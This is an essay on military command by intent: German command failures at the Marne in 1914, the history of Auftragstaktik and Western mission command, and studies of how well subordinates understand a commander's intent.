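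Moltke had told Kluck both to drive the French away from Paris and to guard the flank, and the two aims conflicted. Kluck chose the first, more aggressive aim and abandoned his assigned position behind Bülow, which was meant to protect the flank. He could say that he had put the purpose before the task, as the U.S. Marine Corps now advises, but guarding the flank was also a purpose. Moltke did not specify which aim mattered more, although the last words of his message made Kluck responsible for protecting all the armies.

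His gamble did not achieve even its immediate aim. Some of his divisions marched 25 to 28 miles on 3 September to seize the Marne bridges by midnight, but the whole French Fifth Army had already crossed.

In his message of 4 September, Kluck also complained that the other armies' reports of decisive victories had so often been followed by appeals for help. He asked for news of those armies and warned that he could make no more important decisions without it. He believed that the Germans were winning along the entire front, but Rupprecht was stuck in front of the French fortresses in Lorraine. Between 31 August and 2 September the French commander-in-chief, General Joseph Joffre, sent several corps and divisions west by rail from there and the neighbouring front. Many of them went towards Paris, and Kluck was exposing his flank to the city.

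Allied airmen saw Kluck's move, and by the evening of 3 September the British had told Joffre and the military governor of Paris, General Joseph Galliéni, that almost all of the First Army was moving south-east. At nine the next morning Galliéni ordered the new French Sixth Army, under General Michel-Joseph Maunoury, to prepare to attack Kluck's flank, then telephoned Joffre's headquarters to propose the attack. Joffre at first preferred to attack south of the Marne, but that evening Galliéni told him the army was already committed to the north bank. Joffre agreed and extended the attack to all his forces on the left.

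Moltke had also worked out that the French were gathering near Paris. On 4 September he ordered the First and Second Armies to stop and face the city. The radio message did not reach most headquarters until the next morning. Kluck's army spent 5 September crossing another river, the Grand Morin. By that afternoon, Maunoury's troops were fighting the corps Kluck had left behind.

That evening Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, Moltke's head of intelligence, arrived at First Army headquarters with detailed instructions and explained the general situation. Kluck recalled his staff's "amazement" on learning that the left wing had made no progress. They now understood for the first time why there might be a French army on their flank.

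### The gap and Hentsch's journey

Maunoury's attack forced Kluck to bring his army back to fight along the Ourcq, a tributary of the Marne. On 6 September Kluck sent his II and IV Corps there. His III and IX Corps were still far to the south, covering Bülow's right flank. As the French pressed harder, Kluck pulled those two corps away as well, so that he could turn Maunoury's northern flank and win the battle outright.

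This made sense for the First Army, but it exposed Bülow's right flank and opened a gap between the two armies that only cavalry and a few detachments could cover. The British were opposite the gap. They had retreated further than Joffre wanted and then advanced slowly, but on 8 September they were nearing the Marne. According to Edmonds, their orders for the 9th were to continue north at five in the morning and attack any rearguards they met.

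Moltke knew too little to give a useful order. On 8 September he sent Hentsch again to find out how things stood and to coordinate the armies. Hentsch left Luxembourg by car at 11 a.m. with no written directive. He visited the Fifth, Fourth and Third Armies on the way, and at 7:45 p.m. reached Bülow's headquarters, where he spent the night. He got to Kluck's headquarters at Mareuil around midday on the 9th, roughly 25 hours after setting out.

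By then Bülow was retreating. Pilots had seen four long columns marching towards the Marne and the gap. Hentsch told Kluck's chief of staff, General Hermann von Kuhl, that the Second Army's withdrawal could not be reversed and that the First must go back too. He drew the line it should reach on Kuhl's map in charcoal. Kuhl objected that the attack on Maunoury was fully under way and that his exhausted, intermingled units would find it hard to disengage. Hentsch replied that there was no alternative and that he had full powers. Kluck was close by, but nobody fetched him, and he learned of the visit only after Hentsch had driven off. He ordered the retreat at two o'clock.

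Many Germans later blamed Hentsch for throwing away a victory. Moltke had given him his instructions only in conversation, so it is still unclear exactly what he was authorised to do. A wartime inquiry cleared Hentsch, finding that he had acted solely on the instructions of the chief of staff. Roads to the Great War (2024) reproduces the finding, which General Erich Ludendorff signed. Kluck's own account also supports Hentsch's authority, but Kluck had every reason to insist that he himself had obeyed an order.

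The military position also gives little reason to blame Hentsch. With Bülow retreating, Kluck would have had the British behind him and the French Fifth Army approaching his flank. Kluck conceded that even a victory over Maunoury would have taken days to complete, and that his army might then have had to march alone towards the coast. Herwig regards the story that Hentsch, a lieutenant colonel, deprived Germany of victory as a legend that long hid the real causes, including a faulty command structure, poor supply, outdated signals and incapable commanders.

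### Who changed the plan

By 9 September the German armies had departed from most of the order of 2 August. *Germany's Western Front*, a translation of the German official history, attributes this to both deliberate command decisions and confused communications.

| Date | Departure | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 August | Seventh Army goes south to retake Mulhouse | An army's initiative, with approval from above |
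| 20 August | Sixth and Seventh Armies attack instead of withdrawing | An army's initiative |
| 22–25 August | The left wing tries to break the French fortress line | Order from above, after an inflated report |
| 25 August | Two corps leave for East Prussia | Order from above |
| 31 August | First Army turns south-east | An army's initiative, accepted later |
| 2 September | Moltke gives up the march around Paris | Order from above, after Kluck's turn |
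| 3 September | First Army crosses the Marne ahead of the Second | An army's initiative, against orders |
| 4 September | First and Second Armies must halt and face Paris | Order from above, forced by French movements |
| 6–8 September | First Army moves its corps to the Ourcq and opens the gap | Forced by the French attack, though Kluck chose how to meet it |
| 9 September | The right wing retreats | Forced by the gap; who decided is disputed |

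Few of these departures fit neatly under one heading. Moltke gave the order to break the fortress line because the Sixth Army had exaggerated its success. Kluck turned on his own initiative because the French had escaped from Bülow, and Moltke then based a new directive on the result. One departure led to another, and after the first ten days it is hard to identify a plan that anyone could have gone back to.

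The list probably makes the German command look worse than it was. *Timeline* openly selects events that contributed to command failures and leaves out the times when a commander guessed right. *The Auftragstaktik Problem* calls the same freedom an excellent tool at lower levels, where units that acted at once usually did better than units that waited.

### Four explanations

Kuhl wrote in 1920 that Schlieffen's plan would inevitably have led to victory if Germany had kept to it. He was not a neutral witness, because he had been Kluck's chief of staff and had received Hentsch at Mareuil. His argument has some merit, since two more corps on the right wing might have filled the gap, and Moltke had sent two elsewhere. But Schlieffen himself had written that the army was probably too weak for the operation, and he had counted on far more divisions than Moltke had. General Georg Wetzell, who later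 ran operations at the supreme command, thought Moltke had improved the plan. Extra troops would also have needed food and ammunition from the same distant railheads.

The opposite view is that the plan could never have worked. Zuber estimates that an army which reached the Somme on the 31st day of mobilisation would have needed at least another 20 days, until 21 September, to march around Paris. Kluck reported on 4 September, after a shorter march, that his men had reached the limit of their endurance.

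The Germans might well have won the battle of the Marne, but it is much less likely that this would have won them the war. HistoryNet calls the battle "a close-run thing", and Kluck cites French sources to show that Maunoury was considering a retreat on the evening of 8 September. Tappen, the chief of operations, had forecast victory throughout August, but he conceded afterwards that a triumph on the Ourcq would not have been decisive, and that the British would have fought on even if Paris had fallen. His admission carries some weight because it contradicted his earlier judgement. It suggests that better command could have given Germany a stronger position in September 1914, but probably not the quick end to the war that the whole plan depended on.

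Some of Moltke's contemporaries blamed him for controlling too little. General Moriz von Lyncker, chief of the Kaiser's military cabinet, wrote on 13 September that the necessary tight leadership had been totally lacking, and Moltke lost his post the next day. The comparison with Joffre seems to support Lyncker. Joffre travelled constantly, sent his commanders hundreds of personal instructions, and by his own count removed two army commanders, ten corps commanders and 38 division commanders. Moltke first toured his armies on 11 September, two days after the retreat had begun.

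Joffre had the advantage over Moltke of fighting in his own country, where he could use the telephones and railways, but Allied coordination was still shaky. On 4 September the British chief of staff and his deputy made incompatible agreements with two French generals, and the British commander, unsure what Joffre wanted, retreated for another day. Edmonds compares the British and the French Fifth Army on 5 September to the two halves of a double door swinging open. The Allies therefore had a gap of their own, some fifteen miles wide, and were lucky that Kluck was in no position to use it.

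Tighter control from Luxembourg would also have meant orders that were up to a day old. Moltke's directive of 4 September was quite detailed, but it was out of date when it arrived. *The Auftragstaktik Problem* argues that he needed either a permanent direct line to his army commanders or an extra layer of command, with headquarters halfway to the front. The extra layer might not have worked, because Germany had tried something like it by putting Kluck under Bülow, who used his authority to protect his own army. A commander with no army of his own might have done better, but he would still have needed a working link to both Kluck and Bülow.

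The fourth explanation is that the commanders used their initiative without a shared understanding of events, and it fits the first days of September best. Kluck's decision to cross the Marne was reasonable if the French were beaten everywhere, but reckless if they were moving troops to Paris. He thought they were beaten, and headquarters had told him nothing to the contrary. On the French side, Galliéni also acted before he had permission, and then persuaded Joffre, his superior, to change his mind. But the two men had the same air reports and could settle their disagreement by telephone within a day.

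Ignorance does not entirely excuse Kluck. He says in his memoirs that he had foreseen the danger from Paris and wanted more troops to guard against it, while the supreme command felt safe. If this is true, he understood the risk and still left a single weak corps on the flank, so better information might not have stopped him. But the claim may equally be hindsight, since he published the memoir in 1920, when many people blamed him for the defeat. Rupprecht more clearly knew what Moltke wanted and preferred something else, so more information would not have changed his mind.

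These explanations are compatible. The size of the task and the state of the troops left the Germans little margin for error, and the gap opened where and when it did because Moltke, Kluck and Bülow made separate decisions based on different information. Moltke's reluctance to visit or overrule his generals made this worse, and it would have been the easiest of these problems to fix.

One campaign cannot show how much each cause, such as the poor radios or the chief of staff's caution, contributed to the failure, because several things went wrong together. Nor can it show that detailed command would have done better, since detailed orders would have had to go through the same transmitter. But it does show that capable officers who share a training and a purpose cannot always be relied on to act in concert, because Kluck and Bülow drifted apart while each was trying to win the same battle.

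## Where did command by intent come from?

Kluck and Rupprecht had some official backing for their independence in 1914, because the German army had taught its officers for decades that failing to act was often worse than acting wrongly. The army had adopted this view slowly, and experienced generals had opposed it for reasons that still matter.

### An order against meddling

On 16 December 1858 Prince William of Prussia, newly regent for his ailing brother, issued an order about how officers should treat their subordinates. David Stahel, a historian of the German army, quotes it in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*. William complained that superiors who intervened too early killed their subordinates' enthusiasm and kept them from learning to act independently. He added that these superiors also stunted their own development by continuing to do the job they had held before their last promotion.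 Officers later called the order the "Magna Charta of Independence", although the passage Stahel quotes is more about training and morale than tactics.

Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded III Corps, put the order into practice and praised the results in an essay. He told of a staff officer who had calmly carried out an order. A general then told the officer that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

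Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, uncle of the Moltke who commanded in 1914, was running the General Staff in 1858. At its war games that year, he was appalled by how much paper officers used for orders. In *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, published by The Strategy Bridge, the historian Jörg Muth quotes the rule Moltke gave them, that an order should contain only what the subordinate cannot work out for himself.

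Moltke extended this rule to divisions, corps and armies in his *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869. *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) reproduces the main passages. Moltke told commanders to order no more than was absolutely necessary and to avoid planning beyond what they could foresee. The higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders should be, with each level below adding the detail it needs. His better-known remark that no plan reaches with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force rests on the same reasoning. He thought it absurd to wait for orders when nobody could give them, but he believed that an officer, as a rule, did most good by carrying out his superior's will.

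### Königgrätz and Spicheren

Prussia fought Denmark in 1864, Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. New rifles had made it deadly to stand in close formation, so units spread out, and senior officers could no longer see or direct all their men.

At Königgrätz, the decisive battle of 1866, Moltke wanted one Prussian army to hold the Austrians from the front while another attacked their right flank. General Albert von Bonin, a corps commander in the flanking army, received a letter during the night that allowed him to advance before his superior's orders arrived. He waited for the orders anyway, and his leading troops did not set out until 9:30. General Constantin von Alvensleben of the Guards marched towards the gunfire without orders. He brought relief around noon, when the Prussians in a wood were close to defeat, and the king gave him Prussia's highest decoration for bravery.

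Four years later, a subordinate's initiative wrecked Moltke's opening move against France. Moltke wanted the Second Army to pin down the French near the border while the First Army, under General Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, struck them in the flank and rear. On 3 August 1870 he ordered Steinmetz to gather his army to the right of the Second. Steinmetz instead advanced straight on the French at Spicheren, across roads that Moltke had reserved for the Second Army. This cut off the Second Army's leading troops from its main body and disrupted its supplies. The Prussians won the battle of Spicheren on 6 August, but they lost twice as many men as the French, and Moltke lost his chance to surround the French just inside their border.

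Moltke responded by tightening control. For the next few days, only the royal headquarters could assign or change the armies' roads. Steinmetz tried to protect his independence by hiding the location of his headquarters. After the big battles of mid-August, when the armies were pursuing the French, Moltke went back to general directives. He therefore adjusted how much freedom he gave his commanders, allowing less when several armies had to share the same roads.

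In its published account, the General Staff openly criticised Steinmetz only for hiding his headquarters, and passed no judgement on his advance to Spicheren. It also praised the "enterprising spirit" of Prince Friedrich Karl, who in 1864 had attacked the Danish town of Missunde early and failed, with nearly 200 casualties. Moltke had written beforehand that a river crossing there would be very difficult. Sonnenberger concludes that the Staff presented such cases this way to encourage officers to use their initiative without fear of being judged in hindsight. This may have been good teaching, but it makes the official histories poor evidence of how often initiative succeeded.

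Later writers disagree about the junior officers. Nelsen (1987), in *Auftragstaktik*, writes that captains and lieutenants who had to decide for themselves in 1866 and 1870 often caused disasters because nobody had trained them for it. Stahel writes that young officers contributed decisively in many cases, and notes that their initiative sometimes made up for their superiors' mistakes. Both probably happened many times. Even some generals needed encouragement to act independently. General August von Goeben wrote on the eve of the battle of Gravelotte in August 1870 that he kept telling his subordinate generals to do so.

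In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing*, the retired Greek general Panagiotis Gkartzonikas describes how Karl Woide, a Russian general, attributed Germany's victory over France largely to the initiative of subordinates. Woide published a book on the subject in 1895. He also called initiative a double-edged sword and warned against confusing it with a furious urge to attack anywhere. He failed to change the thinking of the Russian army's leaders but had some influence in Germany.

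### The normal tacticians

After 1871 German officers argued for decades about how much freedom to allow subordinates. Those who wanted less became known as the "normal tacticians", and included Generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski. They wanted binding regulations under which every unit would train in the same formations and procedures, with individual judgement allowed only within those limits.

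The normal tacticians had a reasonable argument. Infantry attacks had become more complicated but still depended on bringing many men and rifles to bear on the same place at once. If every captain chose his own way of attacking, the companies might not arrive together. One normal tactician argued that even excellent generals and ideally trained junior officers would achieve little if the troops were not used to fixed forms and firm control of their fire. The normal tacticians also feared that officers would take more independence than anyone had meant to give them, as Steinmetz arguably had.

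Under the infantry regulations of 1888, a battalion commander was now to fight by giving missions to his companies, and to override them only when an obvious misunderstanding or mistake threatened to pull the battle in the wrong direction. In the foreword, Emperor William II threatened to retire officers who restricted the freedom that the regulations deliberately left open. Moltke had also promoted the idea from above. According to Muth, he visited the military schools, sat in on lessons and corrected the teachers.

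The argument continued until German officers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, and the regulations of 1906 confirmed the principle. A subordinate now had a duty to disobey or alter an order if events had overtaken it or if the officer who gave it was in no position to direct its execution. He had to report what he had done and take full responsibility for it. The same regulations condemned officers who made arbitrary decisions without regard to the larger operation, or who replaced obedience with a know-it-all manner. They could therefore be used either to defend or to condemn Kluck's turn in 1914.

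### How old is Auftragstaktik?

Historians disagree about when the word *Auftragstaktik* appeared. Stahel finds the first uses in German military publications of the 1890s, alongside rival terms such as *Auftragsverfahren*, or "task system". Sonnenberger dates it to 1906. Nelsen thinks that former German generals coined it after the Second World War. According to Gkartzonikas, German officers before 1914 hardly ever used it and usually spoke of *Selbständigkeit*, or independence. The earlier appearances in print show that Nelsen is wrong about who coined the word, but he may be right that it came into general use only after 1945.

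Sources also disagree about how old the practice is. Muth traces it to the seventeenth century, and the U.S. Army to the reforms that followed Prussia's defeat at Jena. The Army's account is careless, since it dates Jena to 1809 instead of 1806 and calls Prussia's war of 1870 a "Franco-Russian War". It also lists Moltke among the reformers, although he did not join the Prussian army until 1822.

Stephan Leistenschneider found that command by intent neither grew naturally out of Prussian tradition nor resulted directly from the post-Jena reforms, although the reforms gave later thinkers a starting point. Stahel considers Leistenschneider's study of the years 1871 to 1914 the first truly scholarly treatment. The earlier regulations support its conclusion. Those of 1812 recommended initiative for skirmishers, but those of 1847 went back to mechanical rules for most of the army. The generals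 also argued about the practice for thirty years, which would be unlikely if the tradition had been unbroken.

### What German officers actually did

How officers behaved is harder to establish than what the regulations required of them. Nelsen describes a shift towards detailed orders in the trenches of the First World War, and then back towards initiative when the Germans introduced new methods of defence and assault between 1916 and 1918. But Stahel cites a recent study suggesting that trench warfare reduced the use of command by intent from 1917 onwards.

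Between the wars, radio revived the dispute with the normal tacticians. The case for giving subordinates independence had rested partly on slow communications. In 1914, for example, messages could take a day to reach the German right wing. The officers who debated this in military magazines agreed that initiative was valuable, but some doubted that units still needed as much freedom if a commander could reach them in minutes.

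Marco Sigg, a historian who compared the theory of Auftragstaktik with its use between 1869 and 1945, found some support for these doubts. According to Stahel's summary of Sigg's case study of three German divisions in the Second World War, officers at the lower tactical levels seldom acted without first consulting a superior. Their superiors had better communications and led from the front, so they could direct these officers closely, which left them little scope or need to act alone. In a 1944 document, the head of training for a reserve army put the proportions at "Deviation from the order 5%, adherence to it 95%."

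The three divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, so they may not represent an army on the attack. The 5 per cent is also a training officer's rule of thumb, and there is no sign that anyone counted. Nor does following an order 95 per cent of the time mean having no freedom, as a distinction of Sonnenberger's makes clear. He separates three degrees of initiative:

- Subordinates choose how to carry out the mission they have been given. They need no special justification for this.
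- They depart from the mission but still serve the superior's intent. The situation must have changed so much that the superior would not have given the same mission, and there must be no time or means to ask.
- They depart even from the intent, for example to seize a chance that the superior never imagined, or to save a unit from losses out of proportion to anything it could achieve.

Only the second and third involve deviating from the order. A battalion commander who finds her own way to an intact bridge is still following orders. The German army could therefore have given junior officers much freedom over method while expecting them to depart from the mission very rarely.

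Sigg found too much independence at higher levels. Senior commanders insisted on freedom of action even when they used it to contradict the intent of their orders. He blamed ambition, rivalry, resentment of superiors and a constant tendency to exaggerate what an attack could achieve. Stahel adds that by the Second World War it was not unusual for senior officers to do as they preferred and claim to be following their orders "to destroy the enemy". Orders this broad excluded almost nothing, so they could hardly restrain anyone. The panzer generals of 1940 and 1941 are the best-known examples of such officers.

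Sigg suspected that a special "cavalry" or "tank mentality" might explain this behaviour. Stahel, who has written a book on the panzer generals, thinks Sigg is broadly right, but that the aggression ran through the whole army. The panzer generals also fought one another for scarce resources, attacked their rivals in reports to higher commands, and competed for medals and promotion.

Leading in this way caused heavy casualties among officers. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union, the 20th Panzer Division reported that half the officers in its infantry brigades were casualties. Sigg could not separate the effect of Auftragstaktik on these losses from that of leading from the front. Either way, losing well-trained officers badly harms an army that depends on their judgement.

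### Adoption in the West

The U.S. Army had long known the principle. Its field regulations of 1905 said that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". If events might change before an order arrived, it was to stress the objective and leave the means open.

American interest grew in the 1980s. The Army emphasised mission orders in the 1982 and 1986 editions of its main manual, *Operations*, and Nelsen urged it to adopt the whole German approach. He expected electronic warfare to cut units off from their headquarters. He also cited exercises at the Army's National Training Center, where the speed of the enemy's attack usually overwhelmed battalion commanders who tried to control even part of their force in detail. In Britain, General Sir Nigel Bagnall, who became head of the army in 1985, promoted similar reforms.

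American officers at first tended to call the idea "directive control". In *Auftragstaktik, or Directive Control, in Joint and Combined Operations*, Keithly and Ferris (1999) recall it as a catchword of the decade, although the 1986 manual only alluded to it. The 1993 edition described initiative as acting independently within the commander's intent. According to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, the term "mission command" entered US Army doctrine only in the early 2000s.

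The U.S. Army's current definition, from 2019, describes mission command as the Army's approach to command and control that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized ...". The 2012 definition began with the commander's exercise of authority, but the new one does not mention the commander, according to War Room, the Army War College's online journal. The phrase "appropriate to the situation" matters more in practice than this omission, because it lets a commander decide that a situation calls for close control.

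NATO went further in 2022, when it promoted mission command from an important component of its command philosophy to the overarching philosophy (Sjøgren and Nilsson, *Multinational Mission Command*, 2025). The latest *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) combines centralised planning and clear intent with decentralised execution and "disciplined initiative". Commanders should exercise as little control as the mission and their subordinates' experience allow, provide enough resources, and accept mistakes. NATO has no fixed format for the commander's intent, but the intent usually contains a purpose and one or more objectives. The purpose is meant to guide subordinates whether events go better or worse than expected.

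Not every armed force has moved in this direction. Australia's joint doctrine used to treat mission command as a single concept, but according to the Australian Army Research Centre, it now places command on a spectrum between prescriptive command and mission command. The newer approach is closer to what Moltke did in August 1870.

### Only words, or only a legend?

Many critics think Western armies have adopted the vocabulary of mission command without the practice. Muth wrote in 2016 that it existed in the U.S. Army "only on paper", and that this would not change until the Army reformed how it selects and educates officers. He found parts of the Army's manuals incomprehensible, and contrasted them with old German ones, whose sentences rarely exceeded sixteen words. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) also concluded that the Army was unlikely to produce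 the command culture it describes.

According to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, said that many soldiers found command by intent "confusing or insincere". The U.S. Air Force admitted in 2023 that it had spent decades centralising while praising decentralisation in its doctrine. Keithly and Ferris cite a study of the military response to the Los Angeles riots, which found that commanders directed their troops far more closely than they could have in battle. Keithly and Ferris suspect that political sensitivity makes commanders control their troops more tightly.

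NATO faces a further problem because its officers come from different armies. René Ochs, in *Mission Command* (2020), found that members understand and apply the idea differently, and that this can harm operations. Sjøgren and Nilsson interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders and concluded that the alliance's commanders lack some of the tools that national armies use to put the doctrine into practice. They recommend making sure that officers read and discuss the doctrine.

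Other critics object to the German model itself. Stahel thinks there was never a golden age of Auftragstaktik, and Sigg warns against equating the historical practice with its modern descendants. Modern German and Australian forces, for instance, tie leadership to law, ethics and care for their soldiers, while the German army before 1945 cared only about military effectiveness. The American historian Robert Citino doubts that anyone can transfer the practice out of the society that produced it, but the military historian Martin van Creveld and the business writer Stephen Bungay think other armies can copy it.

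Gkartzonikas is also wary of crediting mission command with every success. Many commentators have used it to explain Ukraine's victories over Russian forces. If they are right, Ukraine learned in a few years, or even months, what other armies have struggled with for decades. He thinks people may be giving the name "mission command" to whatever works. He adds that the Red Army defeated the Wehrmacht without practising it.

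The two complaints are compatible. Muth wants Americans to import the spirit of Auftragstaktik unaltered, but Sigg's research suggests that this spirit included generals who ignored their superiors' intent. Junior officers in the three divisions Sigg studied also probably didn't act independently very often. The U.S. Army still falls short of its own manuals, according to its own generals. But the evidence on how far it falls short is mostly testimony and anecdote, and none of these critics measured how often modern officers depart from their orders or what happens when they do.

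## Do subordinates understand a commander's intent?

Command by intent assumes that subordinates who lose contact with their commander will decide roughly as the commander would have wanted. This can fail even in an army with sound manuals and generals who are happy to delegate, because people misread one another. In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army officer, tested the assumption on sixteen company commanders. About half of their decisions matched what their battalion commanders wanted, or only a third by a stricter count.

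### Two statements for one river

The U.S. Army's manual on mission command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), lets commanders choose the format of their intent but suggests three parts: the broader purpose, key tasks and the end state. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do however it carries out the operation, such as controlling a piece of ground. The end state may cover the enemy, the ground and civilians as well as the troops. Some versions of intent add the method, a broad outline of how the force will reach the end state, or the risk the commander will accept. In *Command Intent* (Stouffer and Farley, 2008), a collection of research published in Canada, Colonel Bernd Horn includes acceptable risk in the definition.

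Suppose the division commander at the river writes this:

> We will conduct a rapid, violent river crossing and destroy the enemy. First Brigade will seize the road bridge by 06:00 behind ten minutes of artillery fire. Second Brigade will cross by 09:00 and advance along the main road, with Third Brigade in reserve. At the end of the operation all three brigades will be across the river and ready for further tasks.

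The statement of intent sounds decisive, but almost all of it describes method, and the method depends on a bridge that is about to blow up. Once the bridge is gone, the battalion commander on the bank knows only that the division wants to be on the other side and to destroy the enemy. The commander could satisfy the end state as written either by waiting two days for engineers to build a good bridge or by ferrying the infantry over and leaving the tanks behind for a while.

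Now suppose the division commander writes this instead:

> We are crossing the river to cut the enemy's road, so that his army cannot get away tonight. We must get tanks over wherever they can cross, and keep enemy guns off the crossing while we use it. By dark our tanks will hold the road, with enough fuel and ammunition to stay until morning. I would rather have a third of the division on the road tonight than all of it tomorrow.

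With the second statement, the battalion commander can choose a slow ford that can take tanks instead of a quick footbridge that can't. If she finds the far bank empty, she can send the first tanks up the road without waiting for the rest, because she knows from its last sentence which to favor when speed and strength conflict. The second statement is slightly longer than the first, so brevity alone doesn't make a statement useful.

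A subordinate cannot learn what neighbouring units are doing from the commander's intent alone. *Initiative and Intent* (Ryan, 1997), a study by a U.S. Army major, separates three kinds of information a subordinate needs to act alone: the overall purpose, the results essential to it, and the unit's own role in relation to the units around it. It assigns the first two to the intent and the third to the concept of operations.

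Ryan also shows how easily commanders slip from stating a result to stating a task. A commander could write that the force must breach the enemy's defences, destroy his reserve and pass another unit through. The commander could instead write that it must open a flank for the main attack and stop the enemy counter-attacking from the west. The second version still makes sense if somebody finds a way around the defences.

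### Short enough to remember

The U.S. Army wants soldiers two echelons down to remember the intent without having the order in front of them, and warns that anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. The commander who writes the intent seldom briefs these soldiers in person. A division commander can explain the intent to a brigade commander and answer questions, but a battalion commander may get only the text, so it has to make sense on its own.

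In practice commanders write much more. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ran from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck describes a brigade commander at the National Training Center, the U.S. Army's desert exercise ground in California, who was proud of how clear his statements were. Most of one statement listed what each unit should do, down to the hill that one battalion should secure. Later in the exercise, that brigade commander was asked by a battalion commander to clarify the battalion's mission. He replied, with some frustration, that unless the battalion got one particular thing right, another unit would not be able to get through. Shattuck thought this reply was a better statement of intent than the one the commander had laboured over.

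Captain Dotterer's *Commander's Intent*, which gives company commanders advice based on training exercises, found that their intent statements were long partly because they tried to support the intents of both their battalion and their brigade and ended up repeating everything in them. His remedy is to finish the sentence "If we do nothing else during tomorrow's mission, we must ..." A commander with several conflicting missions should ask the superior which one matters most. The answer to that question would have helped Kluck in September 1914, when Moltke gave him two conflicting aims.

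Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War, let others write the rest of his orders but wrote the paragraph stating his intention himself, and it was usually the shortest one.

### Ninety years of changing the format

The U.S. Army has repeatedly changed what it wants a statement of commander's intent to include. *Commander's Intent* (Patterson, 1995), a history of the concept in American doctrine, begins with Eben Swift, an instructor at Fort Leavenworth who borrowed the idea from German writers in the 1890s. Swift put the senior commander's intentions in a letter of instruction, which had no fixed format or length. The field regulations of 1905 titled the second paragraph of an order "Intentions of the Commanding Officer." A year later, Swift wrote that no subordinate outside the staff needed to know the commander's future intentions.

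The practice faded from American doctrine after 1945. Patterson suspects that commanders in Vietnam saw little need for it because they could hover over a company in a helicopter and direct it by radio, though he concedes that he has no direct evidence. The term that returned in 1982 came from the German army's manuals of the time, and Lieutenant Colonel Huba Wass de Czege, who wrote the new definition, had not read Swift.

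That definition did not survive into the published manual, because several senior officers disagreed with it. The Army then relied on commander's intent for six years without defining it. Ryan recalls that officers filled the gap with anything from a summary of the plan to bravado. Later instructions settled the matter several times, in different ways:

| American guidance | Purpose | Key tasks | End state | Method | Risk |
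|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the force, 1988 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operations manual, 1993 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Staff college text, 1996 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff manual, 1997 | Optional | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *ADP 6-0*, 2019 | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | No | No |

Some of this was confusion. The 1988 message called its paragraph a "concept of operation statement", so many commanders wrote one in addition to the intent they were already writing. Most officers ignored the 1993 manual and kept to the format the staff college taught.

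The intent sits between the mission, which already contains a "why", and the concept of operations, which explains how, and it can overlap with both. Officers who add method to the intent repeat the concept of operations and make the statement longer. To remove the overlap, the 1997 manual made the purpose optional, because the mission had already given it. Ryan called this a serious mistake, since he thought the broader purpose was the most useful part of the statement. He also predicted that officers would read "key tasks" as orders to seize or destroy something. The 2019 manual restores the broader purpose and warns against that reading of key tasks, which seems to vindicate Ryan on both points.

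The dispute continues in Canada, where Lieutenant-Colonel Matthew Rolls argues that armies should remove the separate intent statement from the order because it is unnecessary (Rolls, in *Commander's Intent Redux*). He thinks it should be simple to express what a unit has to do and why without one. His argument is reasonable if the mission gives a clear purpose at every level, since officers managed for a long time with nothing more elaborate.

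### What the text leaves out

Two Canadian defence scientists, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, thought the written statement was the smaller part of conveying intent. They write in *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (Pigeau and McCann, 2002) that a year of study convinced them that neither soldiers nor researchers agreed on what command and control were. They defined the two together as establishing common intent to achieve coordinated action.

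Pigeau and McCann define explicit intent as whatever people communicate openly about an operation, including orders, questions and answers. Implicit intent is all the expectations and values a listener needs to understand it. They draw the two as a pyramid, with explicit intent as the small tip. Personal expectations, which come from experience with particular people, are just below the tip. Military expectations, which come from doctrine and training, are next, and the values of the society the soldiers grew up in are at the bottom. Pigeau and McCann consider explicit intent the most visible part of intent and the least influential.

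Even the better of the two river statements depends on the lower layers. "Holding the road" has a technical meaning that the battalion commander learned at a school. She also has to judge whether "by dark" is a hard limit, and officers who have worked for this general may know that he always means midnight when he says it. She knows without a written order that she may not clear the ford by shelling a crowd of refugees. Another general could sign the same statement and mean something slightly different by it.

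The contribution of each layer is much harder to determine. David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski, who review the theory in the collection by Stouffer and Farley, note that no evidence supports the pyramid's proportions and that the layers overlap. They also warn against circular reasoning, in which someone claims that good command needs common intent and then treats good command as evidence that common intent exists. Researchers can avoid this only by measuring understanding separately from success.

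### Sixteen company commanders

Shattuck had already tested whether subordinates understand a commander's intent, using four active-duty battalions (two tank, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry). Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real exercise, to defend an area and be ready to counter-attack. He and his staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including his statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to him. They thought the study was practice in writing orders.

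An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something stopped the companies from completing their missions, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the second, the companies had finished their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. The investigator chose situations in which the battalion commander's intent contained enough information to guide a decision. The battalion commander explained what he would expect each company commander to do, and the company commanders said what they would do. The investigator then compared their answers with the battalion commander's.

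Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53 per cent. In three of those 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right answer by accident. In another three, the response differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but he accepted it because the officer was thinking along the right lines. Excluding these six leaves 11 matches, or 34 per cent of the episodes.

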